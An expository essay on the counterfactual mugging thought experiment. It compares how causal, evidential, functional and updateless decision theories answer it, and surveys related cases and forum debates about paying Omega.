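# Counterfactual mugging: whether a capable agent should pay, and which decision problems are fair

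## The case and the ideas needed to follow it

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which choices are rational for an agent with given beliefs and goals. An agent can pay a small sum and get nothing in return. In other circumstances it would have received a large sum, but only if it was the kind of agent that makes the small payment. Philosophers and AI researchers use the case to distinguish between theories of rational choice that agree about most ordinary decisions.

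Vladimir Nesov described the case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that can predict what you would do, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. Do you pay?

### What the stipulations rule out

Nesov stipulates that Omega is completely honest and doesn't play with words, so it really tossed a coin and really would have handed over the $10,000. You therefore can't refuse on the ground that the story is probably a scam, though that would be the right response to a stranger telling it in the street. One commenter under the post replaced the $100 payment with the murder of fifteen people, and another replied that you would then be more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. The puzzle is about an agent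 that knows the offer is genuine, so this reply, though sensible, dodges the question, as a third commenter pointed out.

Omega can also work out what you would do if asked, even when the coin lands heads and it never asks, so you can't expect to collect on heads while privately intending to refuse on tails.

Your choice has no side effects either, so paying the $100 earns you no gratitude or reputation. You will also never see Omega again. If Omega came back every week, much of the puzzle would go away, since paying today could raise your chance of a payout next time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote much of the early work on these problems, has argued for paying in the repeated version for this reason, according to an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum where Nesov posted the case. Even theories on which you should refuse the one-off deal seem to support paying in the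 repeated version.

In Nesov's case, you learn of the game only after the coin toss, so you had no chance to bind yourself to paying beforehand. With advance notice, you could have signed a contract that fines you for refusing, for example, and you would have had little left to decide when Omega asked.

The remaining stipulation, which Nesov adds in a postscript, is that the coin is deterministic, so it lands the same way in all but a negligible share of worlds. This matters because of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which a quantum event with two possible results leads to branches of reality in which each result occurs. A reader who accepts this could treat a quantum coin toss as a transfer in which one version of you loses $100 and another, just as real, receives $10,000. With a deterministic coin, almost no world contains a version of you who receives the money.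 The heads branch is only something that, for all you knew earlier, might have happened.

One commenter offered an everyday version that helps show how much the stipulations matter. A lottery company has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend and neighbour Bob buys a ticket for you and picks the wrong one. He now wants his $100 back. Two people answered that you owe it to him. Others replied that you have a long relationship with Bob and want to encourage such favours, and that nothing in the story makes your prize depend on your willingness to cover a loss. In counterfactual mugging, you have no such relationship with Omega, and only a prediction connects your $100 to the $10,000.

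### Before the toss and after it

Some vocabulary makes the conflict easier to state. An *act* is what an agent does in the situation it is in. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it might face. Only two policies matter in this case, paying if Omega asks and refusing if Omega asks. The *ex ante value* of a policy is its expected value calculated before the coin's result is known. For the paying policy that is

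0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

For the refusing policy it is $0, because a refuser loses nothing on tails and Omega gives a refuser nothing on heads.

| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Ex ante value | Value once you know it is tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The two right-hand columns rank the policies in opposite orders, and they differ only in whether you know how the coin landed. To *update* is to revise your probabilities based on what you observe. When you learn that the coin landed tails, your probability for heads falls from 0.5 to zero, so the $10,000 no longer contributes to the sum.

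An *updateful* agent evaluates its options using what it has just observed, so it compares −$100 with $0 and keeps its money. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that was best by its earlier probabilities, so it pays. The updateless agent knows that the coin landed tails and uses that knowledge to find out which part of its policy applies, but it still includes the heads branch when it calculates which policy is best.

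Nesov observed that paying looks like a good idea before the toss and a bad one after it. He closed by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is "an example of winning". The word alludes to a slogan popular on the forum, that rationalists should win. LessWrong's entry credits Nesov with pointing out that one could read the slogan as advice not to pay.

### Four theories of choice

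The theories in this dispute all have the agent maximise expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, but they differ over which probabilities to use. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose effects it expects to be best. The probabilities of the outcomes depend on the option chosen, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT takes this dependence "to be causal rather than merely evidential". *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) drops the causal requirement, so the agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out.

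CDT and EDT disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), you face a transparent box A with $1,000 in it and an opaque box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A CDT agent takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is in box B and taking box A adds $1,000. An EDT agent takes only box B, because doing so is strong evidence that the box contains $1,000,000. Agents who take only box B get $990,000 on average, and agents who take both get $11,000.

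The second case comes from Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you promise to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when you arrive. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent already knows it is safe, so it would regard being $1,000 poorer as bad news. Neither would pay. If they are clever enough to foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them in the desert. Parfit's hitchhiker is closer to counterfactual mugging than Newcomb's problem is, because in both cases the agent decides whether to pay after learning something that seems to make paying pointless.

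*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, is the rule to choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it is carried out or predicted. They compare an agent and a good predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both add 6,288 and 1,048, both will display 7,336, though neither causes the other to do so. An FDT agent therefore doesn't consider a scenario in which it takes both boxes after an accurate predictor has predicted that it will take one, so it takes one box. It also pays the driver.

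FDT is easy to confuse with EDT, but another example from the same paper shows how they differ. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Under standard EDT, you should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because the lesion doesn't run or model anyone's decision procedure.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is the rule to choose the policy with the highest ex ante value and follow it whatever you observe. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes this as doing "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". UDT is closely related to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they also prefer a version in which the agent selects whole policies, but their paper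 uses single acts for simplicity.

### Who ends up with the money

In counterfactual mugging, the agent who pays Omega loses $100 and gets nothing in return, while an agent who refuses in the same situation is better off. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent who takes one box usually gets the million, and the hitchhiker who pays loses $1,000 but survives. Much of the later argument depends on this difference, and conclusions about Newcomb's problem may not carry over to counterfactual mugging.

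In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski calls a case *all-upside* when reasoning from your earlier point of view is better for you in the situation you are in, and *mixed-upside* when the gains go to other possible selves that the self making the decision no longer believes in. His example of a mixed-upside case is counterfactual mugging, which LessWrong's entry contrasts in this respect with Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker.

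A comment under Demski's post, which he accepted, suggests why the hitchhiker belongs with the all-upside cases, even though paying is a pure loss once you are in the city. In such cases, if you chose differently, your present situation would never have come about. If the driver judges correctly, she leaves anyone who would keep the $1,000 in the desert, so no such person reaches the city. On the tails branch of counterfactual mugging, however, you face Omega whether or not you pay, and those who refuse leave with more money.

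Demski adds that in mixed-upside cases the claim of higher expected value depends entirely on the agent's *prior*, meaning its probabilities before the evidence came in. With Nesov's payoffs, paying has the higher ex ante value as long as the prior probability of heads was above roughly 1%. An agent that gave heads a lower probability would have no ex ante reason to pay, and nothing that happens on the tails branch after the toss could make up for a badly chosen prior. The prior isn't in dispute in Nesov's case, because everyone knows the coin is fair, but it is harder to determine when a mathematical fact replaces the coin.

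### Where the case came from

The idea behind counterfactual mugging predates the name. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) has a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. As Yudkowsky later summarised it, the predictor fills box B only if she predicts that you will take that box alone whether you see it full or empty, and she errs 1% of the time. If you see box B empty and still take only that box, you get nothing and give up the $1,000 in the other one. The only reason to do this is that agents who would do it nearly always find box B full. Yudkowsky at first credited Drescher with counterfactual mugging itself, then corrected the attribution to Nesov.

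A closer precursor came up in the comments under Nesov's post. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a story by Josh von Korff, then a graduate student in physics at Berkeley. Each day, a traveller in Ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road. The traveller may give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if, and only if, the traveller would have given a penny to a beggar that day. Von Korff's general rule was to plan all your future decisions so that they maximise your expected utility as of now, and then to stick to the plan, which means giving the penny. This rule is very nearly UDT. But giving is easier to accept in von Korff's story, where the meetings happen daily and a generous traveller collects gold on other days, than in Nesov's case, where the deal happens only once.

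In July 2009 Yudkowsky put the case on a list of problems that his unpublished theory, timeless decision theory, couldn't handle. He was sure that the agent should pay, since an agent that expected many such offers would alter itself to pay. But he had no general procedure that led an agent to pay when it already knew how the coin had landed.

Wei Dai supplied one the next month in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009). He wrote that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish soon, so he had tried to put the forum's ideas together himself. He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives the AI's memories and observations as input and has to choose an output. The algorithm looks at all the programs that might describe the world, works out how each would run given each possible output, and picks the output with the best expected result. It has no explicit step for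 updating its probabilities. Dai's first worked example is counterfactual mugging, with the faces of the coin swapped. His proposal later became known as updateless decision theory. Within days, Yudkowsky followed with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Its one-sentence version is to choose as though you controlled the logical output of an abstract computation, and FDT is built on the same idea.

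Omega puts some people off, and Scott Garrabrant later devised a card game with the same structure but no mysterious stranger. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob can't see her but reasons very well about how she plays. He then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, so she loses a full dollar whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. So Alice does better ex ante by hiding a low card and losing 25 cents, even though she could reveal it for free. Her low card corresponds to tails in counterfactual mugging, and accepting the 25-cent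 loss on it lets her keep a high card secret.

According to LessWrong's entry, there is broad agreement that an agent with the chance to commit itself in advance should take it, and the dispute is only over whether an agent that had no such chance should pay. It is also unclear whether the case is a fair test of how well an agent chooses, or whether Omega simply gives money to agents of a certain type. A third question is what a capable agent that can foresee such offers should do before anyone tosses a coin.

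## Working out what each decision theory recommends

Under every theory in this dispute, the agent either compares −$100 with $0 and refuses to pay, or compares $4,950 with $0 and pays. Four steps are enough to find out which comparison a theory leads to, and they also work for Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker.

1. Draw the tree. In counterfactual mugging you have a choice only on the tails branch. On heads, Omega's prediction settles what you get.
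2. Decide what the agent is choosing, which may be an act on the tails branch or a policy for the whole tree.
3. Decide whether the agent conditions on tails, which means dropping the heads branch before doing any sums.
4. Decide what varies with the choice. When the agent imagines paying instead of refusing, it has to imagine some other things changing too, and the theories disagree about which.

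Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes expected utility in a form that leaves the fourth step blank:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

Here w is a way the world might be, u(w) is how much the agent values w, and cr(w : a) is a placeholder for the agent's confidence in w on the supposition that it does a. EDT replaces the placeholder with the probability of w conditional on a, and CDT replaces it with the probability that w would come about if the agent did a.

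### The verdicts

A CDT agent maximises E[V | do(act), tails], where E is the expected value and V is the money. The *do* operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting a variable directly, recalculating everything causally downstream of it and leaving the rest unchanged. On the tails branch, paying affects only the agent's money, so the agent compares −$100 with $0 and refuses.

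An EDT agent maximises E[V | act, tails]. Paying is good evidence that Omega would have predicted payment, but on tails the prediction doesn't affect the money, so this agent refuses too. However, the EDT formula skips any act the agent gives probability zero, so an agent certain that it will pay never evaluates refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that with extreme enough expectations you can get an EDT agent to do anything.

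Under timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, Omega's prediction varies with the agent's choice because both depend on the same computation. But the agent still conditions on tails, and after tails the prediction doesn't affect its payoff. It maximises E[V | do(output), tails], which is −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent refuses. This is why Yudkowsky listed the case among those his theory couldn't handle.

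Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, break UDT down into two ideas. One is policy selection, where the agent finds the best policy and only then looks up what it prescribes for the actual observation. The other is the logical counterfactual, the same supposition about the algorithm's output that an FDT agent makes. A UDT agent therefore maximises E[V | do(policy)] without conditioning on how the coin landed. It calculates an expected value of $4,950 for the paying policy, looks up what that policy prescribes for tails, and pays.

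FDT's recommendation depends on how its formula treats the observation. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation, a CDT agent maximises E[V | do(act = a), obs = x], and an FDT agent maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]. P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. In the FDT formula, x appears only in the name of the variable that the agent sets, which is the output of the FDT procedure on input x, so the agent does not condition on having observed x. An FDT agent that sees tails therefore considers what would follow if its procedure returned "pay" on the input "tails". That output loses $100 if the coin lands tails, and gains $10,000 if it lands heads and Omega computes the same output. The expected value is $4,950, so the agent pays.

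Yudkowsky and Soares aren't quite consistent about this. In the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent can see that box B is full, their expression includes the condition obs = full, but their arithmetic ignores it. Their total for taking one box includes the 1% of cases where the predictor errs and box B is empty, which an agent that conditioned on seeing a full box would exclude. That agent would calculate $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking one, so it would take both. The extra condition looks like a slip, especially as they write elsewhere that FDT agents act as they would ideally have precommitted to act. If the condition were applied literally in counterfactual mugging, the FDT agent would refuse to pay. It would also refuse if it had already updated P on tails, so the verdict that it pays assumes that P holds the probabilities from before the toss.

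Meacham arrived at a similar rule from within academic philosophy. A *comprehensive strategy* is a function from decision problems to acts. Under Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, the agent uses its initial credences and utilities to rank comprehensive strategies by expected utility, then does what the best strategy prescribes for the problem it faces. In symbols, it picks the strategy s with the highest Σ cr₀(w : s) × u₀(w), where cr₀ and u₀ are its initial credences and utilities. For an agent that initially thought the coin was fair, the best strategy includes paying Omega. Soares and Fallenstein group this proposal with Dai's.

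The rule still contains the placeholder, so you can read it evidentially or causally. The agent pays on the evidential reading, but on the causal reading it pays only if adopting a strategy can causally affect Omega's prediction. If Omega had made its prediction before the agent existed, for example, the agent's strategy could not affect it, so the agent would refuse.

| Theory | What the agent varies | Coin | Pay | Refuse | Verdict |
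|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The act and its effects | Tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| EDT | The act and whatever it is evidence for | Tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Timeless decision theory | The output of its computation | Tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| UDT | The policy | Open | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| FDT | The output of its procedure on the input "tails" | Open | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Cohesive decision theory | The comprehensive strategy | Open | $4,950 | $0 | Pay, with the causal proviso |

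### Choosing a rule and ignoring the coin

A UDT agent differs from a CDT agent in two ways that people often conflate. It chooses a policy instead of an act, and it doesn't update on how the coin landed. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli use causal diagrams to distinguish these differences in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023).

An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. A *mechanised* causal graph adds a second node for each variable, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's *decision rule*. Including this node lets the graph show that a good predictor's prediction depends on the agent's rule, and can be made before the agent decides.

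Counterfactual mugging is easy to draw this way. The decision rule has arrows to both your decision on tails and Omega's prediction. The coin has an arrow to your decision, because you learn how it landed, and another to the payoff, because it determines whether your decision or Omega's prediction counts. You can then make each of the two changes separately and compare the payoffs of paying and refusing.

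| | Agent conditions on tails | Agent leaves the coin open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sets the decision | −$100 | −$50 |
| Agent sets the decision rule | −$100 | +$4,950 |

In the top right cell, the agent ignores the coin but still sets only its decision. Setting the decision directly cuts it off from the rule, so Omega's prediction doesn't change, and paying costs $100 half the time for no return. In the bottom left cell, the agent sets its rule, which does change Omega's prediction, but Omega pays out only on heads, which the agent has already ruled out. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 only if the agent both ignores the coin and sets its rule.

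MacDermott and colleagues draw the same conclusion in general. They add that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing the rule makes any difference to an agent that still conditions on what it sees. They therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

They also use the graphs to sort decision theories. An agent can condition on its choice, intervene on it causally, or intervene on it logically, and it can do each with or without updating, which makes six theories. In the transparent Newcomb problem, agents following the three updateful theories take both boxes and agents following the three updateless ones take one. The graph for counterfactual mugging splits the six the same way, with only the updateless agents paying. An FDT agent therefore pays Omega because it is updateless, not because of logical dependence, which gets most of the attention in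 discussions of FDT. An updateless CDT agent also pays, as long as its rule is a cause of the prediction. Logical dependence matters in other problems, such as a prisoner's dilemma against an identical twin, where an updateless CDT agent defects and an FDT agent cooperates.

Agents following different decision theories would want different data. Suppose somebody has kept a record of thousands of agents who met Omega, showing each agent's rule, how the coin landed and what the agent ended up with. An EDT agent looks only at the tails rows and finds that payers were $100 down. An updateless EDT agent looks at all the rows and finds that agents with a paying rule came out $4,950 ahead on average. For CDT, MacDermott and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigns acts in a way the predictor can't foresee. For updateless CDT, the trial would assign decision rules instead. They can't describe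 a trial for FDT even in principle, because nobody has a worked-out theory of what would change if an algorithm gave a different output everywhere. They suggest updateless EDT as an adequate substitute, since the two seem to give different recommendations only in problems that philosophers already regard as dubious.

The graph also lets us check that the problem makes sense. In some versions of the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent could resolve to do the opposite of whatever prediction it sees, and then no predictor could be accurate. Meacham bars such agents from the game. Counterfactual mugging doesn't need this restriction because you never see a prediction that you could set out to falsify. Omega asks you for money because the coin landed tails, regardless of what it predicted.

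### A predictor that makes mistakes

Now suppose Omega is fallible and predicts correctly with probability q, whether the agent is a payer or a refuser. On heads, a payer collects only if Omega predicts correctly, and a refuser collects if Omega predicts incorrectly.

Pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × q × $10,000 = −50 + 5,000q

Refuse: 0.5 × (1 − q) × $10,000 = 5,000(1 − q)

With Nesov's payoffs, paying has the higher ex ante value when 10,000q > 5,050, so Omega's accuracy q only has to exceed 0.505, slightly better than chance. If Omega is right 99% of the time, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing $50. If Omega is only guessing, paying is worth $2,450 and refusing $2,500. For a payment c and a prize R, the threshold is 1/2 + c/(2R), so the required accuracy falls toward 1/2 as the prize grows relative to the payment.

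A single accuracy figure can mislead, however. Suppose that 95% of people would refuse, and that Omega predicts refusal for everybody. It will be right 95% of the time, but nobody will get the $10,000, so paying will be a pure loss. The case for paying depends on how much more likely Omega is to predict payment from a payer than from a refuser. With these payoffs, the difference must be more than one percentage point.

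An agent that conditions on tails refuses to pay however accurate Omega is, because it gives no weight to the heads branch, where Omega's prediction determines the payoff.

### Paying because you might be the prediction

An agent that takes account of everything it has seen can still pay. Omega might predict what you would do by simulating you being asked. The simulated you would hear that the coin landed tails, exactly as the real you would, so hearing this doesn't make it certain that the coin did land tails. You might be in a simulation that Omega is running because the real coin landed heads.

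Let s be your credence that you are the simulation. If you are, paying gets the real agent $10,000, and if you aren't, it costs the real agent $100. As long as you care about the real agent's money, paying is better when

s × $10,000 > (1 − s) × $100,

which means when s is more than about 0.0099. The agent here is updateful and counts only the ordinary effects of its act, so CDT can recommend paying on this ground.

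The right value of s depends on how Omega works. If it simulates you only on heads, one being hears the request whichever way the coin lands, which suggests that s should be 0.5. The expected gain from paying is then $4,950, the same as the ex ante figure. If Omega runs the simulation before the toss, the simulated answer matters only half the time, and the threshold rises to about 0.0196. The condition about caring matters too, because a simulated agent that values only what happens to itself has no reason to send money to someone outside.

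*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024) examines how far this reasoning extends. Its decision problems contain *dependants*, which are parts of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, such as a twin, a simulation or a prediction. A *dependence function* takes the agent's probabilities of performing each act and returns the probabilities for the dependant. For a perfect simulation, the two sets of probabilities are the same.

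The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already shown in 1997 that, with exact copies, a CDT agent can accept the ex ante best policy if it divides its credence among the positions it might be in according to how often, on average, each one comes up. It accepts the policy in the sense that, if it expects to follow it, no other act looks better. Cooper and colleagues prove the same for any differentiable dependence function, which roughly means that the dependant's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy. In this case, the agent has to give more credence to being a dependant that is more sensitive to its policy.

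According to the theorem, a CDT agent can accept the best policies, but it may also be able to accept bad ones. In one of their examples, a variant of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, and the agent can accept it. The agent can also accept always defecting, or the worst policy available, which is to cooperate with probability about 0.36.

Counterfactual mugging fits their definition of a decision problem. The coin puts the world into one of two states: on tails the agent chooses, and on heads the prediction takes the place of that choice. A prediction of "pay" yields $10,000 and a prediction of "refuse" yields nothing. If the agent pays with probability p and the prediction is "pay" with the same probability, the ex ante value is $4,950 × p. This value rises with p all the way to 1, so paying for certain is the only policy that a CDT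 agent with the right beliefs can accept here. For a predictor with accuracy q, the same calculation again shows that paying is better when q is above 0.505.

The theorem depends on what the agent may believe. Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave observations out of their main setting, partly so that the agent can still think it might be a dependant that sees something different. In their example, twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours. An agent that looks at its shoes and concludes that it can't be the other twin may be unable to reach the ex ante best policy using CDT. The coin plays the same role in counterfactual mugging. If you treat it as settled that the coin landed tails, you give no credence to being the prediction on heads, so the theorem doesn't apply.

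The approach can also fail when the dependence function has a jump. Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts any chance at all that the agent will drink it. The agent values good wine at 1, abstaining at 0 and being poisoned at −100, so the ex ante best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects never to drink should also expect the wine to be safe, and then drinking looks better. It doesn't help for the agent to think that it might be the demon's prediction, because it expects the real agent to abstain whatever the demon does. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable beliefs about where the agent is will make CDT recommend abstaining. An Omega that rewarded only people who were certain to pay would create a similar jump in counterfactual mugging. The theorem for smooth cases would no longer apply, although an agent that gave equal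 credence to being the prediction and being the real agent could still accept paying.

Someone who thinks a CDT agent should refuse can reply that Omega doesn't have to simulate anyone. Nesov requires only that Omega can tell what you would do, and it might do this by studying your character or proving a theorem about your brain. One could also argue that an honest Omega wouldn't tell even a simulated person that the coin had landed tails when it hadn't. Either way, s falls to zero, and the updateful agent again compares −$100 with $0.

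Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, because whether you might be a given thing should depend only on how it behaves or functions, and an accurate prediction matches whatever you do. This assumes much more than that you couldn't tell from the inside whether you were a good simulation. A prediction can be a line in a proof, which doesn't hear a request or wonder whether to pay, and it is hard to see why somebody who is wondering should think they might be such a line.

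You might still be less than 99% sure of this, and that much doubt would make paying worthwhile. But the amount of doubt needed depends on the size of the prize. If Omega offered $200 instead of $10,000, s would have to be more than one third, while the paying policy would still be worth $50 ex ante. A UDT agent would pay at those stakes, but a CDT agent that only slightly suspected it was a prediction would keep its money.

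## Testing the reasons to pay

Suppose you are certain that the coin landed tails and that you aren't a simulation. Paying the $100 won't get you $10,000, so a good reason to pay must still hold when you know this. In 2019 Chris Leong, a writer on LessWrong, went through the usual reasons and found most of them unconvincing, despite leaning towards paying. Leong pointed out that it doesn't help to repeat that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, because the refuser already agrees with that and replies that it didn't land heads.

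### Wanting to be an agent that pays

A popular argument for paying is that you should want to be a payer, because before the toss a payer's expected winnings are $4,950 higher than a refuser's. Being a payer just means paying when Omega asks, so on this argument you should pay when it does. One commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* supports this by imagining that the coin lands the other way, and Omega apologises and explains that you would have received $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that you would refuse. You would then wish you were a payer. The commenter concludes that if you want to be the sort of person who does X in some situation, then when it arises "you'd better bloody well do X".

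Leong accepts that before the toss you should want to be someone who would pay, but denies that this gives you a reason to pay after it. You made no commitment, because you hadn't heard of the game. In Newcomb's problem, you want to learn that you were always going to take one box, and you learn this by taking one box. In counterfactual mugging, once you know the coin landed tails, you want to learn that you were never disposed to pay, since lacking that disposition costs you nothing on tails. You learn this by keeping the $100.

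The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2022) describes a more general form of the argument. We might first want to become agents who blindly make the choices of those who do well in a given situation. We could then easily move to choosing acts deliberately because agents who do well are disposed to choose them. Schwarz counts FDT and Meacham's theory among the results of this reasoning. But in counterfactual mugging, who does well depends on what you count as the situation. Agents who pay do better over the whole game, but among agents who have already seen tails, those who refuse do better. The argument therefore supports paying only if you have a separate reason to judge agents by the whole game.

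The value of being a payer also depends on whom you expect to meet. Another commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, a being as reliable as Omega that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and nothing to people who would have paid. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p, and will otherwise play Omega's game. Being a payer is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × p, so you should want to be a payer only if p is below about 0.33. In Nesov's case, you know that Omega is real and have no evidence of a No-mega, so this doesn't change the calculation.

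Someone who did make a commitment is in a better position. Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, recommends committing as early as possible to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. This commitment covers games you have never heard of, as long as you made it before you met Omega. When you later pay, you do so out of loyalty to your past self, much as you might get up early because you told yourself the night before that you would. Schmied doesn't call this payment rational.

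Schmied argues that this works better for Nesov's deterministic coin than judging dispositions or rules by their consequences. Once you know that the coin was always going to land tails, an ordinary updateful evaluation, even of a disposition, gives no weight to heads. But a commitment helps only if it binds you. If you can abandon it when Omega asks you to pay, Leong's objection applies again, because refusing would show that you weren't really committed.

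### Approving a choice and then rejecting it

Abram Demski replied to Leong that people comparing decision theories are usually working out in advance how they would like to decide later. From that position, Demski counts it against a set of principles if they favour committing to an act beforehand but reject the same act in the moment. The agent's preferences are the same at both times, so it needs some other reason to change its mind.

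New information is often a good reason to change a plan, but Demski uses a trip to a grocery store to show why it isn't one here. If you plan to go to the store and then learn that it is closed, it is sensible to change your plan, because you never thought you should go even if it was closed. It would be strange to decide that you should go even if the store is closed, then learn that it is closed and go home. A CDT agent does something like this in counterfactual mugging. Before the coin flip, it wants its future self to pay if the coin lands tails, but when the coin does land tails, it refuses.

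A little algebra shows why this conflict doesn't come up in everyday planning. The value of a plan for the store is

P(open) × (value of what you do if it is open) + P(closed) × (value of what you do if it is closed).

Each act appears in only one term, so the best plan is made up of the best act for each situation, and updating gives you no reason to depart from it. For counterfactual mugging, the value of a policy is

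0.5 × (what your act on tails gets you on tails) + 0.5 × (what your act on tails gets you on heads).

The same act now appears in both terms because Omega predicts it. An agent that updates on tails drops the second term, which contained the whole case for paying, even though its plan already allowed for tails.

Leong granted that this counts against a decision procedure but didn't find it conclusive. It might persuade somebody to part with $100, but perhaps not to undergo torture. Leong also imagined a version in which Omega would have saved your life on heads and asks for your hand on tails, and asked why you should lose a hand over a commitment you never made. Demski answered that people already understand such exchanges. If somebody would risk great harm to save your life, you might think it a good deal to sacrifice a hand to save theirs, since it could have been your life at stake. Unlike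 Nesov's case, though, that example involves a real person who benefits.

Each then accused the other of circular reasoning. Leong objected that Demski defends giving weight to the heads branch by pointing to better average results, when that average already includes the heads branch. Demski replied that judging a theory by the value it obtains in the situation the agent is in is just as circular. An EDT agent that uses this standard will approve of EDT, and a similar argument can justify any other theory. Leong admitted having no argument from first principles for considering only the actual branch, and had taken this as the default because most people start there.

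I think both charges are fair.

 

Demski's assumption does hold for a reader who considers the case in advance, because no one has tossed a coin yet and both results are still possible. The argument therefore gives that reader a good reason to become an agent who pays. An agent that Omega surprises has the same reason only if it already accepts that it should follow the principles it would have chosen beforehand.

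In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described agents who follow standard decision theory through a sequence of choices and end in disaster because they can't bind themselves. They held that a disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if the rule leads to it only when the agent can't bind itself. Nesov's agent can't bind itself either, so on their view its poor prospects wouldn't count against CDT. Meacham argues that their claim has surprising consequences elsewhere in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. Demski's argument depends on Meacham being right about this.

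An agent is *reflectively consistent* if its own way of deciding gives it no reason to adopt a different one. One commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* argued that reflective consistency requires full updatelessness, because an agent that could make itself a payer today, before a game tomorrow, should do so on ordinary expected-utility grounds. The commenter added that an AI wouldn't keep an inconsistent theory for long, but this prediction about capable agents doesn't give you a reason to pay on tails.

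The requirement also needs limits. If Omega threatened everything you valued unless you adopted some foolish decision theory, you might adopt it, but that wouldn't show that your old theory was defective. A participant in the same discussion suggested that an agent is inconsistent when it regrets decisions that result from foreseeable changes in what it knows. Counterfactual mugging meets this narrower test, because the agent can foresee that it might learn the coin landed tails. Demski was less sure that an agent could be reflectively consistent while uncertain about mathematics, and thought it might be necessary to give up the requirement.

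### When both sides of the coin cost $100

Leong eventually settled on a different reason to pay, the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, which another forum user, cousin_it, had found independently. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells you the result and asks for $100 whichever way it landed. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. With a perfect predictor, the four possible policies have these results:

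| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on tails | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on heads | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who pays on both sides gets $9,900 for certain, and someone who refuses on both gets nothing. This comparison avoids Leong's charge of circularity, because the payer is richer in the branch that actually happens, without any averaging over branches.

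The case counts against a natural principle that seems to support refusing in Nesov's case. On this principle, anything you know before you decide must stay true in every possibility you consider. If you know the coin landed tails, you ignore what happens on heads. But if you follow the principle and treat what you would have done on heads as independent of what you do on tails, you will refuse on tails to save $100. By the same reasoning, you would have refused on heads, so you get nothing either way.

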